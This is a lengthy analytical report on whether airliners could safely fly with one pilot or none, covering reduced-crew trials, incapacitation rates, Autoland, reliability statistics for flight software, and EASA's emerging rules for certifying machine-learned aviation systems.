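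The pilots also found it difficult to decide when to wake their colleague. In the scenario with the sick passenger, four called early, and five waited until a doctor asked for an immediate diversion. Some said they would wait even longer on a real flight, because waking a captain for nothing is embarrassing and the airline's schedule might depend on the rest period.

Like the A320 trial, this trial had no comparison group with two pilots on duty throughout, and it had too few crews for statistical conclusions. It is better evidence of how eMCO could go wrong than of how often it would.

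### When a pilot falls ill

The main danger of leaving one pilot in charge is that nobody may notice if that pilot becomes incapacitated, meaning too ill, drowsy or confused to fly. Sudden medical incapacitation is rare. *In-flight Medical Incapacitation and Impairment of U.S. Airline Pilots* (DeJohn, Wolbrink and Larcher, 2005) found 50 medical events among US airline pilots in six years. Two led to accidents, neither of them fatal. Evans and Radcliffe (2012) point out that these two were not strictly medical, because one involved a contact lens and the other fatigue.

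The same US data put the rate of incapacitation at about 0.45 per million flight hours. *Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management*, by Roelen, Simons and colleagues (2024), also estimates how the risk of sudden and complete incapacitation rises with age:

| Age | Low estimate per million hours | High estimate per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 25–44 | 0.001 | 0.06 |
| 45–54 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 55–64 | 0.06 | 1.0 |
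| 65–74 | 0.16 | 1.6 |

The low estimates are based on deaths from heart and circulatory disease in the general population and the high ones on hospital admissions, adjusted because pilots are healthier than average. The gap between them shows how uncertain the risk is.

Pilot incapacitation hardly ever causes a crash when two pilots are on duty. The ATSB counted 98 incapacitations in Australia between 1975 and early 2006, most of them in airline operations. Ten ended in fatal accidents, all in aircraft with only one pilot. In US figures for the 1980s, the second pilot landed safely after all 51 incapacitations on scheduled airline flights, while 32 cases in charter and similar flying led to 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights. Such records may omit cases in which a lone pilot recovered, and so may exaggerate how often incapacitation kills on single-pilot flights. They are still good evidence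 that a second pilot works as a backup.

ICAO's *Manual of Civil Aviation Medicine* concludes that training can virtually eliminate the risk from pilot incapacitation in cockpits with more than one pilot. It describes a British airline doctor's 1984 report on more than 1,300 simulated cases of subtle incapacitation at critical moments of flight. Training does not help if the same thing disables both pilots, as in 2005, when a Helios Airways Boeing 737 failed to pressurise and its crew passed out from lack of oxygen.

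A rough calculation shows how much the second pilot protects against incapacitation. A rate of 0.45 incapacitations per million hours equals 0.9 per million two-hour flights. If a single-pilot airliner could not land itself and every case ended in a fatal crash, incapacitation alone would cause more than four times as many fatal accidents per flight as IATA counted in 2025. An automatic landing system that saved 98% of those flights would reduce the added fatal accidents to about 0.02 per million flights, or a tenth of IATA's rate.

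In a survey for the EASA study, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, thousands of times the rate of medical incapacitation. The survey did not define "subtle incapacitation", and many respondents probably counted ordinary tiredness. Pilots who opposed smaller crews may also have been more likely to respond. Even if the true rate is a tenth of the reported one, an aircraft with one pilot would need to detect drowsiness and confusion far more often than collapse.

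### Machines that watch the pilot

In a 1971 experiment, pilots took an average of 90 seconds, ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes, to notice that a colleague was pretending to be subtly incapacitated. The EASA study used this as the standard any replacement has to meet.

Roelen and colleagues found no single instrument that could reliably detect when a pilot is incapacitated. Sensors on the head or chest are intrusive, and movement or electrical interference disrupts their readings. Cameras can measure how long the eyes stay closed, but sunglasses and changing light may confuse them. A very sensitive sensor raises many false alarms, while a less sensitive one may need several minutes to detect that a pilot is asleep or dead. European privacy law may also limit the use of pilots' medical data.

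Simpler systems monitor the controls. Boeing has one that displays a message if nobody has touched certain switches for a set time. But in cruise, an alert pilot may have no reason to touch anything for long periods. A system could require the pilot to press a button at intervals, as systems on some trains do, but a drowsy or confused pilot might still press it.

Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes. If the pilot collapsed at a random moment, they would discover it seven and a half minutes later on average. Cargo flights have no cabin crew to make these checks.

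In cruise, if the autopilot is working and the route is clear, an unconscious pilot does not endanger the aircraft, and the sleeping colleague can take over a few minutes later. The delay becomes dangerous if something else goes wrong at the same time. A confused pilot who keeps making changes is more dangerous than an unconscious one, and harder for a machine to detect.

### What the European study concluded

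*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) uses the two trials, the pilot survey and earlier research to examine about 25 situations that a crew might face during an eMCO rest period. One of the most severe is a sudden loss of cabin pressure. At 35,000 feet a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds before becoming too confused to act. The pilot on duty would have to put on a mask at once, and the sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and do the same.

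The other recurring gap was cross-checking, in which one pilot confirms what the other is about to do. Software could check predictable actions, such as shutting down the correct engine. The researchers found no technical or procedural substitute for checking the rest, such as the decision of where to divert. A lone pilot can recheck a decision but may make the same mistake again.

They concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", but they did not show that eMCO is more dangerous. European regulators require a new way of operating to be at least as safe as the present one, so a proposal without that evidence fails.

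Manufacturers told the researchers that eMCO aircraft would have systems to monitor the pilot and reduce workload, but gave no details of how these would work, so the trials put one pilot in a cockpit designed for two. A purpose-built cockpit might produce considerably better results. But the manufacturers can hardly cite untested systems as evidence of safety while withholding the details others would need to assess them.

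The study also compared two pilots on duty with one, but it did not test operations without a pilot. In both eMCO and SiPO, a pilot remains available to take over from the automation. The findings are mostly about how well a second pilot backs up the first, and are little help in estimating how many flights would crash with no pilot at all.

The captain of Air France 447 was resting when the autopilot disconnected. Under extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), the pilot flying would have been alone until the captain returned about a minute and a half later. The second co-pilot's warnings about the climb helped a little, but the two pilots still failed to recognise the stall. The accident supports having a second person to notice mistakes, though it also shows that a second person may not be enough.

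### One pilot for the whole flight

Small aircraft already carry paying passengers with one pilot. In Europe, these flights are limited to certain propeller aircraft with no more than nine passenger seats. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, rejected simply extending these rules to airliners. Their reason was that regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, partly because fewer people can die in a crash.

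Several replacements for the second pilot have been considered. A flight attendant or other employee trained to land the aircraft would have to be on every flight and keep in practice, which would use up some of the savings. A pilot on the ground could help, but the airline would save nothing if each flight had its own. A ground pilot who watched several flights would face long periods of boredom and then a sudden emergency, the same combination that worries researchers about pilots in the cockpit. The radio link would also need protection from failure and attack.

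The remaining option is to let automation replace the second pilot. It could take longer to detect that the only pilot had collapsed during cruise, but it would have to react almost at once during take-off and landing. It would need to continue or abandon a take-off, choose an airport, fly there and land. Flying an airliner with one pilot would therefore be safe only if the aircraft could fly almost entirely by itself.

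The single pilot's main value would then be judgement in situations nobody had foreseen. This makes SiPO an awkward halfway stage, because the manufacturer would have to pay for most of the technology of a pilotless aircraft, while the pilot would spend nearly all the time monitoring and have few chances to practise that judgement.

### NASA's comparison of crew sizes

NASA and the FAA ran an experiment that included ordinary two-pilot flights, which the European trials lacked. Thirty-six airline pilots, in 18 crews, flew a Boeing 737-800 simulator. The researchers compared a normal crew with a reduced crew, in which one pilot was resting when the trouble began, and with a single pilot. The problems included unreliable airspeed, the loss of both engine-driven generators and a hydraulic failure. NASA reported the overall results in 2017.

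Pilots flying alone had a significantly higher workload than two-pilot crews and rated their own safety and performance significantly lower. Yet pilots overcame the failures in every case, regardless of crew size.

Supporters and opponents of smaller crews can both use these results. Single pilots coped with serious failures in a cockpit not designed for one person. But a sample of 18 crews was too small to show whether single pilots would lose one in a hundred such flights that two pilots would have saved, and that difference could greatly affect an airline's accident rate. A single pilot's higher workload also leaves less attention for a second problem.

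The experiment is more useful than the European trials for comparing one pilot with two but, like them, provides no evidence about how either compares with none. NASA never tested whether the 737 could handle the failures without a pilot. In several cases it clearly could not have, because its automation was not built to diagnose the fault or carry out the checklist.

### Autoland

In some systems, the automation is already a fallback for the pilot. The FAA first approved Autoland, made by the US electronics company Garmin, in 2020 for a small propeller aircraft. Passengers can start it by pressing a button if the pilot collapses, and it can also start by itself. It selects an airport based on weather, remaining fuel, terrain and runway length. Then it announces its plans to controllers in a synthetic voice, flies the approach, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine.

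Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A twin-engined Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers on board. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland activated automatically and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. Early reports described the pilots as incapacitated because the system had automatically broadcast a radio message that they were. The operator later said that both were conscious and able to fly, and had decided to leave the system on.

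The landing showed that Autoland could complete an emergency flight in ordinary airspace. It was a weaker test than the first reports suggested, because two fit pilots were watching and could have intervened.

Much of this could carry over to airliners. Many can already land automatically once a crew has set up the approach, so the tasks left to automate are choosing the airport, dealing with traffic and preparing the aircraft. Airbus began testing automatic diversion and landing on an A350 in its DragonFly project, announced in 2023. Automating a diversion is still harder for a large jet, which needs a longer runway and often flies in busier airspace.

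Autoland is designed to land a working aircraft when the pilot is incapacitated. On Qantas 32 and US Airways 1549, the pilots were well but the aircraft were damaged. Autoland chooses among suitable runways, so it could not have helped Flight 1549, which was unable to reach one. It might also have calculated the wrong landing distance for Qantas 32, which had holes in its wing. Autoland could replace the second pilot as a backup in case the other falls ill long before it could replace either pilot in handling a damaged aircraft.

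### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance software since 2014. The software continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. When it takes over, it rolls the wings level, pulls up, and returns control to the pilot.

The automatic system that keeps fighter jets from crashing into the ground waits until almost the last moment to intervene. Its designers' first priority was that it must not cause harm, their second was that it must not get in the pilot's way, and their third was preventing a crash. Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and they would switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

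In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the F-16 dived towards the ground at high speed. The system pulled it out of the dive as the pilot was regaining consciousness. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, has credited the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft. These rescues are unusually clear because recordings show where each aircraft was heading when the system acted.

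An airliner could not copy the F-16's manoeuvre, because the F-16 pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity, and airliners are normally designed for 2.5 g. An airliner's system would have to act sooner and more gently, when it is less clear that the crew has made a mistake. Airliners also fly towards the ground on every approach, so the software would need an accurate position and map to distinguish a normal landing from a crash. False satellite signals already set off nuisance terrain warnings on airliners, and a system that acted on them could endanger the aircraft.

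Autoland and the F-16's system are strong evidence that automation can save people when pilots fail. In the earlier formula, they reduce *e*, the crashes that crews cause, but not *f*, the flights that the automation would lose without a crew. They therefore support adding automation much more strongly than removing the crew. An airline could fit such systems and keep both pilots, which would probably be safer than relying on either alone.

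### Automatic take-off and uncrewed aircraft

Airbus has also automated tasks that pilots still do by hand. In December 2019 an A350 test aircraft made eight automatic take-offs at Toulouse, using cameras and image recognition to follow the runway. The project behind these tests ended in mid-2020 after more than 500 flights. Airbus used about 450 of them to collect video and six to test the automatic functions, with five take-offs and landings on each of the six.

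These tests addressed a gap in existing automation, since ordinary airliner autopilots do not steer the take-off, and cameras could allow automatic landings at airports without precise radio beams. But test pilots were on board, ready to take over, and the tests aimed to show that the technology worked in planned conditions. About thirty successful landings provide almost no evidence about rare failures.

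Aircraft with nobody on board have a longer record, mostly military and mostly poor by airline standards. The US Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper, a large drone that pilots control from the ground, has had roughly four accidents of the most serious class per 100,000 flight hours. That class includes deaths, destroyed aircraft and very costly damage. If the average airline flight lasts two hours, airlines fly around 80 million hours a year, so the same rate would give them about 3,000 such accidents annually.

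The comparison is unfair to automation. The Reaper has one engine and fewer spare systems than an airliner, military missions are riskier than airline flights, and the Air Force can accept more losses because no crew is on board. The F-16, which has a pilot, has a rate in the same range. The Reaper's record shows that removing people from an aircraft does not by itself make it safe, but it shows little else about how an airliner built to fly without pilots would perform.

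Uncrewed cargo aircraft would be a closer model, but they have flown too little to give a meaningful accident rate. From 2011 to 2014 the US Marines used uncrewed K-MAX helicopters to carry about 2,000 tonnes of supplies in Afghanistan, and one crashed when its hanging load began to swing. In November 2023 the US company Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan, a single-engined cargo aircraft, with nobody on board while a remote pilot supervised. If aircraft like these enter regular service, they could eventually provide the missing comparison between flights with one pilot on board and flights with none, without risking passengers.

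### Who wants fewer pilots

Airbus has been the most prominent advocate of eMCO, which would give it a selling point for its long-haul jets and a return on the automation it is developing. Its best argument is that cruise is the quietest part of the flight and few fatal accidents begin there, so a well-rested pilot flying alone for two hours may be safer than two tired ones, especially if both pilots are then fresh for the landing. The A320 trial gave this argument only mixed support. Of the two first officers who had the full rest period, one was clearly less tired than the captain afterwards and the other was just as tired.

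Airlines want to spend less on pilots and be less affected by pilot shortages. In 2021 Reuters reported that Cathay Pacific was working with Airbus on reduced crews for the A350, though the airline had not committed to using them. But Zon and Roelen expected no economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on working hours, because two pilots cannot legally work the shifts that three or four now share. If regulators did relax the limits, an interrupted rest period could leave a crew unable to reach its destination without exceeding them. Pilots in the A350 trial feared that this would pressure them not to wake a resting colleague.

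Pilots' unions oppose both proposals. ALPA in the United States, the European Cockpit Association and the international federation IFALPA have campaigned for at least two pilots on the flight deck at all times. Their members want to protect their jobs and pay, but also their lives, since they can die in a crash they fail to prevent. Their best argument is that nobody knows how much of the present system's excellent record is due to the second pilot, and those who want to remove that pilot should first have to find out. This argument could block an improvement indefinitely if opponents also resisted the trials needed to provide the evidence.

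The dispute affected the research. *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) records that the project consulted Airbus, Embraer, Dassault, IATA and the pilots' federations. But in September 2023 EASA asked the researchers to stop updating and promoting their website, and decided that they should not present their work at public events. Caution was understandable with such a sensitive subject, but less publicity cannot have helped a study that was struggling to recruit pilots.

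EASA has since changed its priorities and now wants manufacturers to develop a "Smart Cockpit", with tools that reduce workload and monitor the crew's alertness, and to prove it on flights with two pilots. It would consider smaller crews only after those flights had shown a safety benefit. This is a sensible order, because passengers would gain from the new tools even if regulators never approved eMCO. Although flights with two pilots can show that a monitoring system detects drowsiness, they can't fully show what happens when one pilot is alone at the controls.

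In the United States, FAA rules also require at least two pilots on airline flights. Like EASA, the FAA has more reason to avoid approving smaller crews too early than too late, because it will be blamed for a resulting crash but rarely for the money or lives that earlier approval might have saved.

In a 2017 survey of about 8,000 people by the Swiss bank UBS, 54% said they were unlikely to take a flight without a pilot and 17% said they were likely to. UBS also estimated that pilotless aircraft could save the industry about $35 billion a year. The survey is old and didn't ask about flights where one pilot sleeps while another flies. People may also become less reluctant once a service exists and tickets are cheaper. Passengers' opinions are poor evidence about safety, because few people can judge how often pilots rescue a flight. Airlines still have to take those opinions seriously, because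 passengers won't benefit from a safer aircraft if they refuse to board it.

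## How reliable automation must be, and how that could be shown

Regulators set their safety limits as chances, so the earlier formula is easier to use here in chances per flight than in flights per million. Here *f* is the chance that a flight would end fatally without a pilot, *s* is still the share of those flights that crews save, and *h* (the earlier *e*) is the chance that a crew crashes a flight the automation would have landed safely. On safety alone, pilots are worth keeping as long as *f* × *s* is greater than *h*.

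### Where the balance tips

Two sets of invented numbers illustrate the comparison. The automation in the second is a hundred times better than in the first.

| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| *f* | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| *s* | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| *h* | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Flights that crews save, per 100 million | 900 | 5 |
| Flights that crews lose, per 100 million | 10 | 10 |
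| Fatal accidents per million flights with pilots | 1.1 | 0.15 |
| Fatal accidents per million flights without pilots | 10 | 0.1 |

In the first example, pilots save 90 flights for each one they lose. In the second, they lose two for each one they save, so removing them would make flying safer.

Pilots stop being worth keeping once the automation's failure rate, *f*, falls below *h* divided by *s*, the share of failures from which crews recover. If *h* is 1 in 10 million and *s* is 90%, that threshold is about 1 in 9 million. If fading skills cut *s* to 50%, the threshold is 1 in 5 million, which the automation reaches sooner. In this comparison, fading skills make pilots less worth keeping unless training restores those skills, although people usually cite Bainbridge's argument about fading skills as a reason to invest in pilots.

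Automation that guards against pilots' mistakes has the opposite effect. If ground-collision software and similar systems cut *h* in the second example to 1 in 100 million, crews would save five flights for each one they lost, even with *s* at 50%.

A regulator could tell whether pilots save lives without measuring *s* and *h* separately. The fatal accident rate would be *f* without pilots and is *f*(1 − *s*) + *h* with them, and the second rate is already known from accident statistics. Pilots prevent more fatal accidents than they cause exactly when *f* is higher than that rate. IATA put it at 0.21 per million flights for 2025, so *f* would have to fall below about 1 in 4.8 million flights before removing pilots would save lives.

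But a worldwide average is too lenient a target for the safest airlines. If an airline already has a tenth of the average accident rate, automation that only matches the average would make its flights ten times as dangerous. The target also assumes that *f* covers everything pilots now do, including tasks that today's autopilots don't do, such as steering around storms.

### Why the autopilot's record does not give *f*

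If an autopilot works on 99.99% of flights, that figure could be far above or far below what *f* requires. Most autopilot failures would not be fatal even without a pilot, because a second autopilot could take over. But an autopilot can also work perfectly on a flight that would crash without a crew, such as US Airways 1549.

Pilots also choose when to use the autopilot. They land by hand in gusty crosswinds, so even a perfect record of automatic landings is little evidence of how the autopilot would have handled the landings that crews flew themselves. On the flights where the autopilot did well, a person had set it up, watched it and changed its instructions when the plan changed.

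### How many safe flights would be enough

The direct way to measure *f* is to fly without pilots and count the crashes. If each flight has a chance *p* of a fatal accident, the chance of completing *n* flights without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*, an airline must complete enough flights without a fatal accident that a system with rate *p* would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 0.05 gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

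The table applies this rule to the 38.7 million flights IATA counted in 2025 and to a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each make 1,500 flights a year, about four a day.

| Rate to rule out | Flights needed without a fatal accident | All the world's airlines | 1,000 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 flights | 300,000 | 3 days | 10 weeks |
| 1 in 4.8 million (IATA's rate for 2025) | 14.3 million | 4½ months | 9½ years |
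| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 9 months | 20 years |
| 1 in 500 million (1 in a billion hours, on two-hour flights) | 1.5 billion | 39 years | 1,000 years |

Automation could therefore be proved as safe as today's airlines in principle, though slowly. A single fatal accident would raise the number of flights needed from 14.3 million to about 22.6 million, which the fleet of 1,000 would take 15 years to fly. Even a system ten times as safe as today's airlines would have a 26% chance of at least one fatal accident during the 14.3 million flights.

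The flights used as evidence must also resemble the flights they are meant to predict. Strictly, a new version of the software is a new system, so its count of flights starts again at zero. Engineers can argue that most of the earlier evidence still applies after a small change, but the A320 recall of 2025 followed an apparently routine update.

The larger difficulty is that somebody has to make these flights before anyone knows whether they are safe enough. Cargo aircraft could make some of them, but would still put people on the ground at risk.

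Europe's test of an equivalent level of safety puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove the pilot. This is reasonable because airline flights with pilots already have such a good safety record. However, approval might take decades even for an aircraft that was safer without pilots.

### Why testing cannot settle it for software

Manufacturers can also test flight software on the ground, where a failure kills nobody. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long such testing would take. They used a requirement typical of life-critical systems, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, which implies an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Testers would have to run a single copy of the system for more than a million years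 before they could expect one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

Computing has become much cheaper since then. If 10,000 simulated copies each ran a hundred times faster than real time, they would cover the same 10 billion hours in a little over a year. This weakens the argument that testing would take too long, but a simulator contains only the faults and weather that someone thought to include. A simulator that Airbus built in the early 1990s would probably have left out the repeated data spikes that made Qantas Flight 72 pitch down.

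Testers usually fix each bug as they find it, and might hope to predict future reliability from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was fixed and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the one-in-a-billion target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Each bug takes far longer to appear than the one before because the remaining bugs are those that rarely cause failures.

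Engineers get very reliable hardware by installing several computers that vote on each result. This works because physical breakdowns in separate computers are mostly independent. Similarly, separate teams can write several versions of the same program, but programmers make similar mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program each processed a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

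Testing cannot rule out such shared mistakes at the failure rates that matter. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. If a shared mistake makes them fail together once in 10 million hours, testers would probably not see a joint failure in a century of testing. If they assumed independence, they would believe the system was over 300 times as reliable as it is.

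Pilots have an advantage over a second program as a backup because a person and a program usually fail for different reasons, so their failures are more likely to be independent. These failures are not fully independent, though, because both may depend on the same instruments. On Air France 447, ice in the speed probes disconnected the autopilot and confused the crew at the same time.

Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a much less demanding requirement or stop trying to prove reliability by experiment. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly found that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Butler and Finelli also predicted that major disasters would become more frequent unless methods changed greatly. Major airline disasters instead became rarer while software took on more of the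 work. That is some evidence that careful engineering can produce software that is more reliable than tests can prove, although pilots were on board throughout.

Mathematical proof avoids some of these problems because it can show that a program meets its specification for every possible input, but it can't show that the specification is right. For example, MCAS on the 737 MAX largely worked as Boeing had designed it, but the design was unsafe.

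### One in a billion flight hours

Regulators already approve systems whose failure would destroy an aircraft, so they need a way to judge them without millions of years of tests. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains the US method for meeting a rule that the agency had just revised in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). A manufacturer lists the ways its systems could fail and grades each by its worst effects.

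| Grade | Typical effects | Highest acceptable chance per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins or much more work | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to be reliable | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

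The FAA calls the lowest of these chances "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects the failure to happen during the combined service life of all aircraft of that type. Still, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability.

The limit of one per billion flight hours came from rough arithmetic done in Britain in the 1960s and later applied more widely. When the British regulator set standards for the supersonic airliner Concorde, it put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. It therefore set a limit of one per 10 million hours for all systems together. The regulator then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of that limit, one per billion hours.

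If an aircraft had 100 such failures, each at its limit, they would cause one catastrophe per 10 million hours. On two-hour flights, that is 0.2 per million flights, about the same as today's fatal accident rate from all causes. Most systems must therefore be more reliable than the standard requires, or have fewer ways to fail. The FAA says the numbers are not accident-rate goals. It says it kept them because experience has shown the resulting safety to be acceptable, but that experience comes from aircraft with pilots.

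Manufacturers calculate a failure rate of one in a billion hours from figures that engineers can measure, because they could never measure such a low rate directly. For example, a part might fail once in a million hours, and its backup might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of already being broken without anyone knowing. If the two failures are independent, they coincide about once in a billion hours.

This calculation does not work for software, because software does not wear out and has no measured failure rate to multiply. The FAA instead accepts "development assurance", a process in which engineers define the requirements, check that they are complete, and verify that the design meets them. The process is stricter where a failure would do more harm. It is a sensible way to prevent errors, but it does not produce a value for *f*.

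The one-in-a-billion rule also doesn't cover some dangers, such as fragments from a bursting engine, which other rules address by different means. An aircraft could meet the rule for every system the rule covers and still need someone to deal with damage like that on Qantas 32.

### Credit for pilots who respond correctly

A failure's severity grade depends partly on the crew. A failure may count as major if pilots can handle it with moderate effort, but the same failure might be catastrophic if nobody is there to handle it. The FAA lets a manufacturer count on the crew's response if that response does not require exceptional skill or strength and does not interfere with other safety tasks.

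To claim credit for the pilots' response in the safety analysis, the manufacturer should check that the warning will appear, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. Specialists review these assumptions and may test them in a simulator. The manufacturer should also consider what would happen if the crew responded wrongly or not at all, but the FAA does not currently consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may assume that the crew responds correctly.

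Such an analysis sets *s* to 1 in the formula. Boeing relied on this kind of assumption when it assessed MCAS. The 2024 guidance puts more emphasis on documenting how quickly pilots respond, as a 2020 Act of Congress required.

Anyone who uses the good record of certified systems as evidence that they could fly alone has to account for the failures that pilots are expected to handle. Certification allows a major failure as often as once in 100,000 flight hours. If that failure would be catastrophic without a pilot, it would have to become 10,000 times rarer, or new software would have to handle it. Manufacturers would need to review every failure they had relied on the crew to manage. Some would be easy to automate, such as switching off a faulty pump. Others would be harder, such as the loss of airspeed readings on Air France 447, which caused the automation to disconnect.

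### Failures hidden in crewed flights

Airlines record enormous amounts of data, but their pilots often step in before a failure becomes visible in it. The better pilots are at this, the more reliable the automation looks. For example, if a crew disconnects an autopilot that has begun to follow a false radio beam, the data will show a disconnection and a normal landing, but not whether the crew would have crashed or recovered if they had waited.

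Engineers could expose these failures by running the new system on ordinary flights without letting it control anything. The system would receive the same sensor readings and instructions as the crew, and a computer would record the commands it would have given alongside the pilots' actions. Where the two differed, engineers would simulate what would have happened if the system had been in control. Most disagreements would turn out to be harmless differences of style. In some, the software would have prevented a pilot's mistake, which provides evidence about *h*, and in others it would have crashed the aircraft, which provides evidence about *f*.

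*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on a draft paper from EASA, the European aviation regulator, says the draft leaves room for "shadow operations" that gather data in service.

Shadow flights would quickly reveal a bad system. With *f* at 1 in 100,000, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft making 1.5 million flights a year would record about 15 cases a year that would have been fatal if the system had been flying, without anyone being hurt. Approving a good system would take much longer. With *f* equal to today's accident rate, the same fleet would record about one such case every three years, and meeting the 95% standard would take more than nine years without any. Carrying the system on every airliner in the world would cut that to months, but rival manufacturers would have to cooperate.

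The method has weaknesses that more flights would not fix. If the pilot turns right where the software would have turned left, the real flight can no longer show what the software would have done next. A simulator has to supply the rest, including the controller's replies, and no simulator had a model of an A380 with Qantas 32's pattern of damage. The method also doesn't test how the software handles the effects of its own small errors, because the pilots keep putting the aircraft back where it should be. If the crew and the software make the same mistake, comparing them will not reveal it.

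Even so, this would be better evidence of how many flights depend on their crews than anything airlines now collect. It would come from real weather, traffic and faults, and collecting it would not require removing a pilot.

### Certifying flight systems that learn from data

Today's autopilot software follows rules that engineers wrote, whereas a machine-learned system learns its behaviour from examples, such as thousands of pictures of runways. Airbus used image recognition for its automatic take-offs, and a future system to replace pilots would probably rely much more on machine learning.

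Automation that is trained on data is harder to check in the usual ways. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) explained that such a system's performance depends heavily on its training data, and that developers may struggle to describe its behaviour fully in a list of requirements. Small changes in its surroundings may also disrupt it. EASA therefore wants evidence about the data as well as the code. Developers would have to declare the conditions in which the system is meant to work, show that the data represent those conditions, and test the system on cases not used in training.

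EASA divides these systems into levels by how much they leave to people:

- Level 0 gathers and analyses information without contributing to a decision.
- Level 1 helps a person understand or decide.
- Level 2 takes decisions or actions itself while a person oversees it.
- Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention.

EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI, on 10 November 2025. EASA proposed them in response to the European Union's AI Act and expects them to maintain the current level of safety. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* described the proposal as the first step in a longer rulemaking process. A second proposal is supposed to connect the general requirements to existing aviation rules, but EASA's list of recent work for the September conference did not include one.

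The agency told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it would initially limit how critical an AI system's job could be, and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. The ban on learning makes statistical sense because a system that changed itself after every flight would never build up a record of safe flights as one fixed version. Developers can test a frozen system and release updates deliberately.

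In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of the third issue of its AI concept paper for comment until 12 August. It is the first issue to explore Level 3, including operations in which the human is remote or absent. The paper is guidance on possible future rules and has no legal force.

For pilots as a fallback, the declared set of conditions is the hardest part. A developer can show that a learned system performs well under those conditions, but airlines keep pilots partly to handle situations outside them. At Level 2, a person can take over in those situations. For Level 3, the blog post on the draft describes two substitutes, a remote person who intervenes when the system raises an alert and a separate oversight system that imitates a watchful human. The makers of the oversight system would have to show that it does not fail in the same situations as the system it monitors, which raises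 the problem that Butler and Finelli described.

A learned system might respond sensibly to damage that engineers had not anticipated, which hand-written rules are unlikely to do. This is an important advantage, but it is also the hardest behaviour to certify, because nobody can assemble representative examples of unforeseen events.

According to the same blog post, the draft would give credit for a "net safety benefit". Certification has traditionally considered only what happens when a system fails. Under the proposal, a system shown to make operations safer overall could qualify for slightly less demanding assurance, unless its failure would be catastrophic. This would move certification closer to comparing the flights a system saves with those it loses, but would exclude systems that replace a pilot entirely.

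*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA has set objectives for developers, but that there are still no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use to meet them.

The first AI systems approved are likely to help pilots rather than replace them. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected systems that warn of a runway overrun, followed by ones that detect other aircraft. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expected to approve no systems that act under human supervision before 2035, and none that people cannot override until 2050. These dates are a trainer's account of EASA's plans and concern the pace of approval more than that of the technology.

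### Reasons that would outlast a tie on safety

If *f* fell until flights were as safe without pilots as with them, pilots would make no difference to expected deaths, and the savings would be a reason to remove them. UBS estimated in 2017 that pilotless aircraft could save $35 billion a year. On 2025 traffic, that is about $900 per flight, or roughly $7 per passenger with 130 on board.

Many passengers might happily pay $7 to have a pilot. Over half of those in the UBS survey said they were unlikely to board an aircraft without one, and in 2023 EASA listed public confidence in AI-enabled products among the questions it had yet to answer. Airlines could partly settle whether passengers would accept pilotless flights by selling tickets for flights with and without pilots and seeing which people bought. People who live under the flight path would share the risk without getting the cheaper fare,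 and they would have no say in those sales, so their consent would have to come through governments.

Legal responsibility is a weaker reason to keep a pilot, because a law could assign it to the airline or the manufacturer, and keeping a pilot mainly to have someone to blame would not help passengers. The captain is now responsible for the flight, and EASA suggests that regulators ask who would be responsible for a decision under advanced automation. The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' body, told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers and bear ultimate responsibility. In the Air France 447 case, however, the appeal court held two companies entirely responsible, although three pilots had been on board.

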